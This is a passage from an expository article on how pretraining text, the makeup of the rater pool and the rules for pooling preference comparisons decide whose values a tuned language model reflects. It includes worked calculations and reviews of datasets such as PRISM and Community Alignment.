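Christian and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the base models by comparing the probabilities that small versions of Llama and Gemma gave to 82 nouns from the first list. The split between agency and communion appeared both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in those fresh from pretraining, so later tuning by Meta or Google cannot be its only source. The researchers then compared "Freedom" and "Love" across all 21 pairings of seven Llama models and three Gemma models. In every pairing, the Llama model favored "Freedom" and the Gemma model favored "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

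The team trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings, to see whether comparisons could erase the difference. In one set of models, trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and then levelled off about a third of the way through training without closing. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered it for "neighbors", while the Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and "marriages". In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, more data narrowed the gap, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more.

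Two other results suggest that training on 100,000 comparisons doesn't always close the gap between reward models built on different base models. The team also trained reward models based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and found an even stronger lean towards communion than in the Gemma-based ones. After 100,000 comparisons, the gap between the Qwen-based models and the others remained. Another developer's Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models also differed clearly from each other, despite being trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. But that developer's method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too, so this result doesn't show that 630,000 comparisons are too few under ordinary training.

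One-word answers are a narrow test of values, though the 2025 study found similar patterns in somewhat longer answers. Christian and colleagues also cite Murthy and colleagues (2026), who tracked how language models trade off values during tuning. The choice of base model had a lasting effect there too, and the gaps narrowed during training but did not close. The evidence that some of the base model's influence persists is fairly strong, at least in models of this size and kind.

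### The second route, through tuning

Pretraining text can also shape the finished model's answers without passing through the reward model. Christian and colleagues write the earlier tuning formula as

tuned probability ∝ base probability × e^(β × reward),

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1, and β is now the inverse of the penalty strength, so a larger β means a weaker penalty.

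Suppose the base model gives the choice answer, which A prefers, a probability of 0.8 and the duty answer, which B prefers, 0.2. If the reward model scores the two equally, training multiplies both probabilities by the same number, so they stay at 0.8 and 0.2. Even if raters were evenly split, users would still see A's preferred answer four times in five.

For the duty answer to draw level, its higher reward has to make up for a fourfold disadvantage:

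e^(β × lead) = 4, so lead = ln 4 / β = 1.39 / β.

With β = 1, the duty answer needs a lead of 1.39, which under the Bradley-Terry model means winning 80% of comparisons. With β = 10, it needs a lead of only 0.139, which means winning about 53.5%. The table shows how often the tuned model would give the duty answer.

| Comparisons won by the duty answer | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
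| 60% | 27% | 94% |
| 80% | 50% | over 99.9% |

Weakening the penalty reduces the influence of the base model's starting probabilities, except when the rewards are exactly equal, but it also magnifies any bias the reward model has inherited from its own base model. If the reward model scores the choice answer 0.2 too high, the odds in favour of that answer rise by a factor of 1.22 with β = 1 and 7.4 with β = 10. Xiao and colleagues (2025) had already shown that the penalty can carry a base model's bias into the tuned model. Christian and colleagues reply that fixing the penalty solves only half the problem, because the reward model has inherited biases too.

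An auditor with access to the base model can check for both. She should record how often it gives each answer before tuning, then compare the reward model's scores with what the raters chose. If raters split evenly but the choice answer scores higher, something other than their votes on that question is affecting the score.

### From a model's values back to particular writers

The experiments show that values survive from pretraining, but not whose text they came from. Llama and Gemma differ in their training methods and design as well as their training text, and that text is not public. Gemma's lean towards communion might come from text by people who put family first, from journalists writing about such people, or from a large amount of greeting-card verse.

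A few studies come closer by changing the training text or examining what is missing from it. To check their measurements, Christian and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on 360 examples in which the answer to a question about the best thing was one of ten words, such as "obedience" and "tradition". The model then answered every test question with one of those words. This links a change in values to known text, though the training came after pretraining and used very repetitive examples. Other teams have made models less vulnerable to misuse by filtering dangerous material out of pretraining text, but that concerns safety more than any group's values. "Stereotyped by Silence" documents how language models leave out languages of Northeast India that are nearly absent from web data. The shortage of text is a plausible cause, as it is when models predict some countries' survey answers worse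 than others', but languages and countries also differ in many other ways.

A more direct test would be to pretrain two small models on collections that differ only in B's pages. In one, those pages would favour duty, as B does, and in the other, researchers would rewrite them to favour choice. Any consistent difference in how the two models answer the question about the mother would measure the influence of B's text. The researchers should ask the question before and after tuning both models on the same comparisons. If the difference appears before tuning and disappears afterwards, the raters' comparisons have overridden B's text. If it never appears, B's pages had no measurable influence on that answer, however many there were.

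## Finding out who gives the feedback

Preference comparisons are easier to trace to people than web pages are, because someone had to recruit the raters. For each comparison, the developer should log who the rater was, what instructions the rater received, which answers the rater saw and which models wrote them. An auditor can then count both raters and comparisons and compare each count with the reference population. The auditor will also need each rater's country, age, education and first language, along with any other information used to define the groups chosen in advance, such as an answer to a survey question on family duty.

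Researchers often leave out details about the people who label their data. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026) examines how researchers in natural language processing report on these people. In work from 2022 to 2025, 68.4% of the reports gave the total number of labellers, up from 49.5% in the four years before. Only 25.2% gave the number of items each person labelled. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether 100 labellers contributed equally or five of them did nearly all the work.

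### Two early pools

The best-documented commercial pools are among the oldest. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, reviewed the public documents for six model families from five companies and found most of the detail in papers from 2022 and 2023.

OpenAI hired its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. About 53% were Southeast Asian and 17% American, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Three-quarters were under 35, so few of them are likely to have had a parent who could no longer live alone.

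The people who supplied Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness and harmlessness all lived in the United States. About 68% were white, 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Anthropic recruited them mainly on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and picked the most prolific workers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that 115 raters made 169,352 comparisons, and that 28 of those raters made most of them. Those 28 averaged more than 3,000 comparisons each, and the other 87 fewer than 1,000. If all 28 preferred the choice answer and all 87 preferred the duty answer, the choice answer would win most comparisons even though three-quarters of the raters opposed it. Anthropic's published dataset doesn't link comparisons to raters, so outsiders can't check whether the 28 differed from the rest.

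The auditor also needs the raters' instructions, because the same click can mean different things. OpenAI told its raters to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For its harmlessness data, Anthropic asked workers to provoke bad answers and then pick the more harmful of two, so picking the duty answer would have counted against that answer. Ziems and colleagues add that project managers and clients, who have power over the raters, often decide which values the labels should reflect.

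A log of paid comparisons can also leave out people who helped shape a model's scores. Anthropic first trained its reward models on comparisons drawn from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes as a sign of preference. Those voters influenced the scores before any of the 115 raters did, and they weren't judging a chatbot's answers.

### What developers disclose now

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, say developers of major models virtually stopped reporting raters' backgrounds and training after 2022. The documents Chalkidis surveyed, up to those for GPT-5 in August 2025, support this. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 in 2023, but not how many people made them or who they were. OpenAI has given no more information about its raters since the InstructGPT paper. Google said it considered gender,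 age and ethnicity in "certain" data projects for the first Gemini model, but did not say whether those projects included preference comparisons.

Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 mention several outside platforms that manage its data workers. These workers choose between answers, grade them against criteria and try to provoke unsafe ones. The description doesn't show where the workers live, or how many are specialists such as doctors or programmers.

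A developer that doesn't report who gave feedback may still have used a broad pool of people. Anthropic, for example, added some non-English feedback for Claude 2 but didn't say how much. But the documentation for current commercial models gives outsiders little help in finding out whose values a model learned, so they will have to test the model itself.

### Two attempts to widen the pool

Some researchers have built more varied pools and published the results rater by rater. In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, often about topics where people's values differ, and scored answers from 21 language models. The median participant held six conversations and made 19 comparisons. The average number of comparisons was 18, which suggests that no small group made most of them.

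According to *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), PRISM's main finding is that people's preferences are subjective and depend on context. PRISM is less useful for learning what people in any one country prefer. It has 20 participants per country on average, and only the samples for the United States and the United Kingdom, 473 people together, are balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. About 99% of the comparisons are in English. Only one person rated each prompt, so a difference between two raters may come from their prompts rather than their values.

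Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Reports of its size can mislead because the project involved two separate groups. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative panel of 15,000 for a survey about which answers people prefer. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters, whom the team hired through a data-labelling platform in 2025. The survey informed the dataset's design, but the dataset does not include the panel's answers.

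| Pool | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater | Not in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 115 | 169,352 | about 1,470 | 0% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 1% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 66% |

The 3,603 raters are much less representative than the survey panel. The team aimed to match each country's users of generative AI, not its adults as a whole, and missed even that target. In India, 69% of the raters were men. People over 55, who had trouble with the software and needed help by video call, made up only 8% of the French raters. Half the French raters had at least started a graduate degree. In the United States, 33% called themselves left-leaning and 17% right-leaning. Everyone needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff had to check written explanations. The team ran a second round of recruitment to fill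 gaps, then picked out 2,215 raters who are roughly balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance education as well.

Even so, the dataset has most of what an auditor would want from a developer. The raters had instructions to give their own opinion and ignore what the company might value. They explained 44% of their choices in writing. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so an auditor can see how much people disagree about the same answers.

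The most active raters still count for more. The median rater completed 26 conversations and the most active completed 249, giving that person nearly ten times the typical rater's weight if every conversation counts equally. But one rater has little influence in a pool this large. Conversations had at most four turns, so the most active rater made fewer than 1,000 comparisons, under half of one percent of the total. Anthropic's 28 core workers had far more influence because the pool was small and nobody else did as much work.

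An auditor should therefore work out what share of the comparisons the most active tenth of raters made, and repeat the calculation within each group. Suppose that group B supplies its full share of 100 comparisons, but one enthusiast made 70 of them. The group then looks well represented, while the reward model has mostly learned the views of one person. (How pooling turns these counts into influence is the subject of the next section.)

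### The answers on offer

A rater can only choose among the answers she is shown. If every answer about caring for an elderly mother recommends considering a good care home, her choice shows which wording she prefers, but not her view that a daughter should take her mother in.

Zhang and colleagues used their 15,000-person survey to find out how often this is likely to happen. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and showed each participant 20. Each prompt came with four answers: two that took opposite sides on a question of values, one that was balanced, and the standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. Most of the prompts tested one of two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One is between traditional and secular values. The other is between "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security,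 and "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy.

People's views varied widely within every country, and differences between countries explained little of the variation. A pool of raters with the right number of Brazilians and Italians could therefore still miss most of the disagreement. This is a good reason to group raters by their views as well as their nationality.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expression side, in a range that covered only 41% of the people surveyed. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' 80 to 91% of the time. The main analysis leaves out cases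 where people picked the standard Llama answer, so it may understate how satisfied people are with what models already write. But the difference in spread between people and models is too large for classification errors alone to explain.

Developers usually collect the answers for a comparison by asking a model the same question several times. Suppose a model gives the duty answer 4% of the time. The chance that four independent tries include at least one duty answer is

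1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15.

In the other 85% of cases, the duty answer can't be chosen, however many members of group B are in the pool. The 15% figure is realistic, since sets of four answers in the study included a traditional one 15% of the time on average. Making the models' writing more random did not reliably help, because it changed the wording more than the values expressed.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues propose "negatively correlated sampling", which makes each kind of answer less likely to appear again once the set includes it. They do this by asking one model to write all four answers at once and telling it that the answers should represent diverse values. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

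The researchers also tested whether the variety of answers changes what a model can learn. GPT-4o played a rater with traditional values and chose between answers to PRISM's prompts. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 on its choices and measured how often the trained model gave a more traditional answer than the original. With direct preference optimization, it did so 50% of the time when the answers came from repeated tries by one model, so it had learned nothing. Using PRISM's original answers from 21 different models raised this only to 53%, while using deliberately varied answers from a single model raised it to 82%. The test shows that a rater's preference can have almost no effect when the answers don't differ in ways that allow her to express it. It doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the trained model, because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results.

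Even varied answers can misrepresent a group's values. Llama generated all the answers in Community Alignment, so the raters saw only a model's version of what people with other values might say. If the answers about duty sound preachy, B's raters may reject them for their tone, and the reward model will learn that B doesn't care much about duty. An auditor can check for this by asking members of each group to write the answer they would have wanted and seeing whether anything like it was among the choices.

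### When a model makes the comparisons

With AI feedback, the log may contain no raters. The auditor then has to trace each verdict to the people who influenced the judging model, including those who wrote its principles. Anthropic took some of Claude's principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, on the grounds that people from many legal and cultural backgrounds drafted it and that every UN member state has ratified at least part of it. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights, which Chalkidis thinks most likely came from a study group that had asked for one.

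A model that judges answers is itself trained on text and comparisons that other people supplied. Their preferences can pass into new models whose answers they never saw, long after the developer has disbanded the pool of raters. Llama 2's reward models, for instance, learned partly from Anthropic's 2022 data, so Meta's model took in some of the preferences of those 115 Americans. A developer that uses a model to judge answers may add another layer of other people's preferences without hiring any new raters.

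Some evidence suggests that judging models have their own leanings. Christian and colleagues' reward models, which are judges of a kind, kept part of the difference between Llama and Gemma even after extensive training on identical comparisons. The survey of 21 models is weaker evidence because it tested them as writers, and a model that rarely writes a duty answer might still judge one fairly. When told which value to look for, GPT-4o agreed with hand labels on PRISM answers 86% of the time for traditional against secular values and 78% for survival against self-expression. A model can therefore apply values that it seldom expresses unprompted. People who write a specific principle probably have much control over the verdicts, but a vague one such as "pick the more helpful answer" leaves more room for the model's own leanings.

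An auditor can measure those leanings with answers that people have already compared. She would show the judging model each pair in both orders, first with a neutral instruction and then with the developer's principles, and compare its choices with the raters'. Community Alignment's 2,582 shared prompts would suit this well. She should compare the size of the majority as well as which answer wins. If people split 60 to 40 in favour of one answer and the model picks it every time, its choices match the majority's but don't reflect the 40 percent who disagreed. Xu and colleagues warn that automated judging often forces a single winner even when people's preferences diverge.

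### Whether a choice records a preference

When we count raters, we assume that their choices reflect what they want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of these choices don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that the same person may answer differently a few months later. People also form opinions on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. Two raters asked which answer is more "helpful" may judge different things, one looking for information and the other for comfort.

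The researchers looked for these problems in PRISM by finding pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or a very similar exchange. In about a fifth of these pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Among 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges, the researchers attributed 25 to raters having no real preference and 14 to preferences formed on the spot. They chose these 44 cases because the scores conflicted, so the shares are weak evidence about PRISM as a whole. Inconsistent scores for greetings and similar exchanges reflected no preference, while those on value-laden topics mostly reflected preferences that shifted with the rater's point of view. For the question about the mother, shifting preferences are therefore a bigger worry than a lack of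 preference. A rater might prefer the choice answer when it mentions "a good care home" and the duty answer when the same place becomes "an institution".

Their second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. When two prompts meant the same thing but used different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 points apart. So most ratings were fairly stable even when the wording changed.

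*Hidden Consensus* raises the separate problem that a rater may find several answers acceptable. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of the 107 prompts. For example, the year of Malaysia's independence could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers won majority approval. If raters have to choose one answer, training will treat the other acceptable answers as worse, even if the pool of raters is more diverse.

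The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted about 65% of all the answers, and if they had done so at random, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-approved answers. The figure shows that the raters accepted answers readily, but not that they agreed on which were good. Their written reasons are better evidence on whether they agreed, since some defended the less popular answers on coherent cultural or practical grounds. People can also accept two answers and still prefer one, and that preference is worth recording.

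Both early commercial projects discarded mild preferences. OpenAI encouraged raters to mark ties but dropped the ties in training, and Anthropic left out comparisons where the rater had expressed only the weakest preference. Suppose 60 of 100 raters would be happy with either answer about the mother, 30 want the choice answer and 10 want the duty answer. If the 60 mark a tie, the reward model is trained on a 75 to 25 split. Reporting that there were 100 raters would not show that only 40 of them affected the result and that the largest group was left out.

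Random choices also reduce a group's influence. If B's raters have no view on 40 of their 100 comparisons and guess, a change of mind by the whole group would alter only the other 60, so the group has the influence of 60 comparisons. The balance between groups need not shift if A's raters guess just as often. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and ideological traits explained little of the variation in consistency, which suggests that guessing was not concentrated in any one group there. Guessing could still be concentrated in one group in another pool, for instance if B's raters mostly saw translated prompts about another country's care system.

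Removing inconsistent raters can change whose values the data reflects. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. PluriHarms interprets this as a sign that inconsistency makes the data too permissive. Another possible explanation is that people who rate nearly everything as very harmful have little room to vary, in which case the filter would favour raters for being strict. Nobody has yet shown that the filter produces a better reward model.

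It is safer to measure consistency before deciding what to do about it. An auditor could show each rater a few of the same pairs again some weeks later, with the answers in the opposite order or the question reworded, and let raters mark both answers as acceptable or say they have no view. The auditor could then report how many of each group's choices stayed the same, alongside the number of raters in the group.

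## Calculating how pooled feedback divides influence

An auditor who knows which group made each comparison can calculate what a reward model will learn from people who disagree. In the simplest case, two groups, A and B, compare a single pair of answers. Suppose every member of A values the choice answer 1 point more than the duty answer on the reward model's scale, and every member of B values it 1 point less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, members of A pick the choice answer σ(1) = 73.1% of the time, and members of B pick it 26.9% of the time.

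Once developers pool the comparisons, the reward model has only the overall rate to fit. If a is the share of comparisons that come from A,

pooled rate = a × 0.731 + (1 − a) × 0.269

learned difference = ln(pooled rate / (1 − pooled rate)).

The second line reverses σ and turns a rate back into a difference in scores.

| Comparisons from A | Pooled rate for the choice answer | Learned difference | Average gain per comparison |
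|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.546 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.685 | 0.78 | 0.8 |

The learned difference stays close to the average gain per comparison. The average gain per person is 0 in every row, because A and B are equally large. When nine in ten comparisons come from A, the reward model scores the choice answer 0.78 higher, even though the population is evenly split.

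To find each group's influence, the auditor reverses its preferences and repeats the calculation. The pooled rate would rise from 0.685 to 0.731 if everyone in B changed their minds, and fall to 0.269 if everyone in A did instead. Reversing A's preferences moves the rate nine times as far, so A has 90% of the influence, the same as its share of the comparisons. That is 40 percentage points more than A would have if each person had equal weight.

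As with the earlier lead of 0.8, users would almost never see the losing answer if the model were tuned with a weak penalty. If everyone in B then changed their minds, it would make no noticeable difference.

### When one side cares more

Influence matches the share of comparisons only because everyone in the example feels equally strongly. Suppose instead that 70% of people gain 1 point from an answer, 30% lose 3 points, and everyone supplies the same number of comparisons. The pooled rate is

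0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526,

so the answer wins by a learned difference of 0.10. But the average gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. The reward model prefers an answer that leaves people worse off on average.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show that this result holds however much the 30% lose. Even if the 30% never pick the answer, the other 70% pick it with probability 0.731, so the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.731 = 0.512, which is more than half.

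Strong feelings still add influence. The pooled rate would move by 0.272 if the 30% reversed their preferences and by 0.323 if the 70% did, so the smaller group has 46% of the influence. That is more than its 30% share of the population, but less than the 56% it would have if influence were proportional to the size of people's gains and losses.

Aouad and colleagues derive a general formula for this discount. They describe each answer by a list of features, such as its length, its warmth and how much it stresses duty. A person's preferences are a matching list, β, of how much she values each feature. (In the formulas for tuning, β stood for the penalty.) If X is the difference in features between two answers, then Xᵀβ is her total preference for the first answer over the second. When the feature differences follow a bell curve centred on zero, pooled training learns a weighted average of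 everyone's lists, with the weights

w(β) = E[σ′(Xᵀβ)].

E means the average over all the pairs. σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability that she picks the first answer. The slope is 0.25 when she is equally likely to pick either answer and close to 0 when she is almost certain to pick one of them. Someone with firm preferences is almost certain about most pairs, so her weight is small.

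The table shows what this means for three people who care about a single feature, when its differences have a standard deviation of 1.

| Strength of preference | Weight w | Strength × weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The person who cares 30 times as much has less than twice the influence on the average. As a preference gets stronger, its weight shrinks towards zero at the same rate, so the product of the two levels off at about 0.40. Pooling therefore limits how much anyone can gain by caring more, much as an election does. Aouad and colleagues overstate this effect when they say that the people with the firmest preferences are ignored in the limit.

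Whether that limit is a fault depends partly on what "firm" means. In the Bradley-Terry model, a firm preference is one that a person expresses consistently. A rater who always prefers British spelling is as consistent as one who always objects to sending parents to care homes, but has much less at stake. Discounting the spelling rater's 3 points seems fair, but discounting the other rater's may not be. However, a system that followed the strongest preferences would give fanatics a great deal of influence.

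More data won't show whether the average gain is positive or negative unless it records who made each comparison. The average gain here is negative, but the pooled rate would also be 0.526 if everyone gained 0.10. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that no method can always rank answers by average utility from such data, even with unlimited comparisons. Repeated comparisons by the same identified people would help, because raters who stood to lose 3 points would stand out by almost never picking the answer.

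### Counting wrong predictions instead

Aouad and colleagues propose reducing the bias by changing the training penalty. The usual penalty depends on the probability the reward model gave to each choice. Their "sign estimator" counts only whether the model ranked the two answers in the same order as the rater. Training then adjusts the scores to agree with as many comparisons as possible.

The researchers prove that this ranks answers by average utility if disagreement is symmetric, meaning that for everyone who values an answer more than average, someone else values it less than average by the same amount. Economic models of consumer choice often assume this symmetry.

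The 70/30 case breaks the assumption because the average is −0.2, so 70% of people are 1.2 points above it and 30% are 2.8 points below. The sign estimator would also pick the harmful answer, because that answer won 52.6% of the comparisons. When there is only one pair of answers and the model can fit it freely, the sign estimator and the usual method always choose the same winner.

The two methods can differ when the same scores have to cover many pairs. Aouad and colleagues construct a case with two features, which we can call warmth and mentions of duty. Half the raters value warmth at 2 and mentions of duty at −1. The other half value warmth at 0 and mentions of duty at 1. On average, raters value warmth at 1 and mentions of duty at 0. But the first half have firmer preferences, so pooled training gives each of them a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.21 for each rater in the second half.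 The resulting reward model scores mentions of duty about a quarter as highly as warmth. Disagreement is symmetric in this case, so with enough data the sign estimator would give mentions of duty a value of 0, which matches the raters' average.

The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, or "digital twins", each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini predicted how each twin would judge 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's 2022 data on helpfulness. The usual method disagreed with the twins' average preference on about 12% of pairs and the sign estimator on about 8%, although the twins' disagreement with each other was not symmetric. When the researchers made the differences between the twins' preferences about 3.5 times as large (a twelvefold increase in variance), the figures rose to 18% and 11%.

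This is reasonable evidence that the method can work when its assumption fails, but no person made any of the comparisons. The twins also disagreed only mildly. For a typical pair of answers, two twins' chances of picking the first differed by about ten percentage points. People asked about care homes may disagree much more. The sign estimator also doesn't correct for unequal numbers of comparisons, so if nine in ten came from A, its result would still match A's preference.

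### Three answers or more

Reward models usually have to rank many answers to a prompt. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that training on pooled feedback ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that adds up how many rivals each voter places below an answer. This is equivalent to ranking answers by their average win rate against the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any answer any score, and equally frequent comparisons of every pair.

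Training stops when the scores predict the right total number of wins for each answer. An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so its predicted total is higher too. Since the predicted and actual totals match, the answer with the highest score has the most wins.

Borda count can go against a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. A colour gets two points for each first place and one for each second place.

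| Colour | Points from the two | Points from the three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Blue | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people prefer blue to both red and green. Without green in the comparison, blue would have beaten red by three votes to two. Nobody ranks green first, but including it changes the result because the two people who prefer red rank green above blue.

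No set of scores can fit these votes exactly. The best-fitting scores are about 1.5 for red, 1.2 for blue and 0 for green, which imply that red beats blue 58% of the time, while the true figure is 40%. An auditor can look for this kind of error by listing the pairs where the reward model's predictions are furthest from the raters' choices.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose the two people who rank red first actually rank blue second. Blue wins by 8 points to 7 if they vote honestly, but if they pretend to like blue least, they produce the table above and red wins. Raters who understood this could gain influence without making more comparisons, although paid workers rarely know which answers compete with which.

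A further result is that Borda count in effect replaces each person's utility for an answer with the answer's position in that person's ranking, so strong preferences lose weight under this rule too. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. A few users need that information to afford college. It matters far more to them than anything else the assistant could say, but they can only rank it first, and the majority's mild dislike outweighs their need.

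### Disagreement that nobody recorded

Raters may disagree because they belong to different groups or because they had different instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model. They studied its effects in Anthropic's 2022 data, where some comparisons favor the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They tested reward models on prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above a safe one on 4% of the prompts. A model trained on the pooled data did so on 25%, because the harmful answers were often more helpful.

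To detect such conflicts, the researchers trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single one, with a wide range where raters' choices conflict. In the separate sets of comparisons, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. In the pooled set, they explained only 53%. An auditor whose log doesn't identify the raters can use this method to find prompts where pooling hides a conflict, but it won't show which raters took which side.

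### How much pooling can cost, and why the pairs matter

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculate how bad the results of pooling can get. They define a method's "distortion" as the worst-case ratio of the best available average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 2 always achieves at least half of the best available average utility.

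The calculation assumes that each person values each answer between 0 and 1 and that people choose more reliably when the gap is larger. A number, s, measures how reliably they choose. If someone picks an answer she values at 0 over one she values at 1 only 1% of the time, then s = ln 99, or about 4.6. When each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

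which is 2.34 for s = 4.6. Even with unlimited data, then, a developer can be sure of only 43% of the best average. The usual method, without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, has a distortion of at most the square of that figure, 5.5, which guarantees 18%.

The penalty makes the guarantee much worse and makes it crucial which pairs the raters saw. A simplified version of an example by Gölz and colleagues fits the question about the mother. Suppose 95% of people assign a value of 1 to an answer that presents both options, 0.22 to the choice answer and 0 to the duty answer. The other 5% assign 1 to the duty answer and 0 to the others. The average value is then 0.21 for the choice answer and 0.05 for the duty answer.

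| Comparison | How often the first answer wins |
|---|---|
| Choice answer against balanced answer | 5.0% |
| Duty answer against balanced answer | 5.9% |
| Choice answer against duty answer | 70% |

If raters see all three pairs equally often, the choice answer scores higher than the duty answer. But if they compare each of these answers with the balanced one 1,000 times and with each other only 10 times, the scores depend almost entirely on the first two rows, and the duty answer scores higher. This does no harm as long as the model can give the balanced answer, which scores highest of all. If the starting model almost never writes that answer and the penalty keeps it rare, tuning can only shift the model between the other two, and it shifts towards the duty answer, which is the worse one. One person in twenty then outweighs the rest because of how often raters saw each pair.

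In examples like this, the loss can grow exponentially with s. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit if developers choose the two answers as a pair instead of drawing each independently. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on users' votes between two models' answers, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

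The researchers designed these as worst cases. The exponential loss arises when the pairs of answers that raters see differ greatly from what the starting model would write. Developers often have the model itself write both answers, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the loss can be in that case. Their results give an auditor good reason to record how often raters saw each pair, but they don't measure how much utility any real model has lost.

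Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend replacing the single score with "maximal lotteries", which assign probabilities to the answers so that no other set of probabilities would beat them on average in head-to-head votes. In the colour example, the lottery always picks blue. If three people's preferences formed a cycle, with each colour beating one rival and losing to the other, it would pick each colour a third of the time. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback approximates these lotteries. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee, 2.34 for s = 4.6, whichever pairs the raters see.

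That guarantee applies only to the average, so a lottery can still ignore a minority completely. An answer that wins 52.6% of votes against every rival gets a probability of 100%, so the harmful answer in the 70/30 case would win here too. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) add in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* that when margins are this narrow, a small error or a change in who gives feedback can reverse the result. Telling a rate of 52.6% from an even split with 95% confidence would take about 1,400 comparisons.

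### Voting on labels before training

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes the penalties used in training as implicit voting rules. Some developers also hold an explicit vote before training, by having several raters judge the same item and keeping only the majority's verdict as the label.

Keeping only the majority's judgment on each pair increases the majority's influence. In the example with nine in ten comparisons from A, the choice answer wins 68.5% of individual comparisons. If three raters chosen at random from the same pool judge each pair, it wins the majority vote 76.5% of the time, and the learned difference rises from 0.78 to 1.18. With five raters per pair, the difference is 1.49. Developers usually hire more raters per item to improve quality, but doing so reduces B's influence if they discard the minority's judgments.

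Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied this practice in HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts. Three paid workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training set. For 42.6% of the disputed posts in the test set, every worker considered the post harmful but only some called it hate speech.

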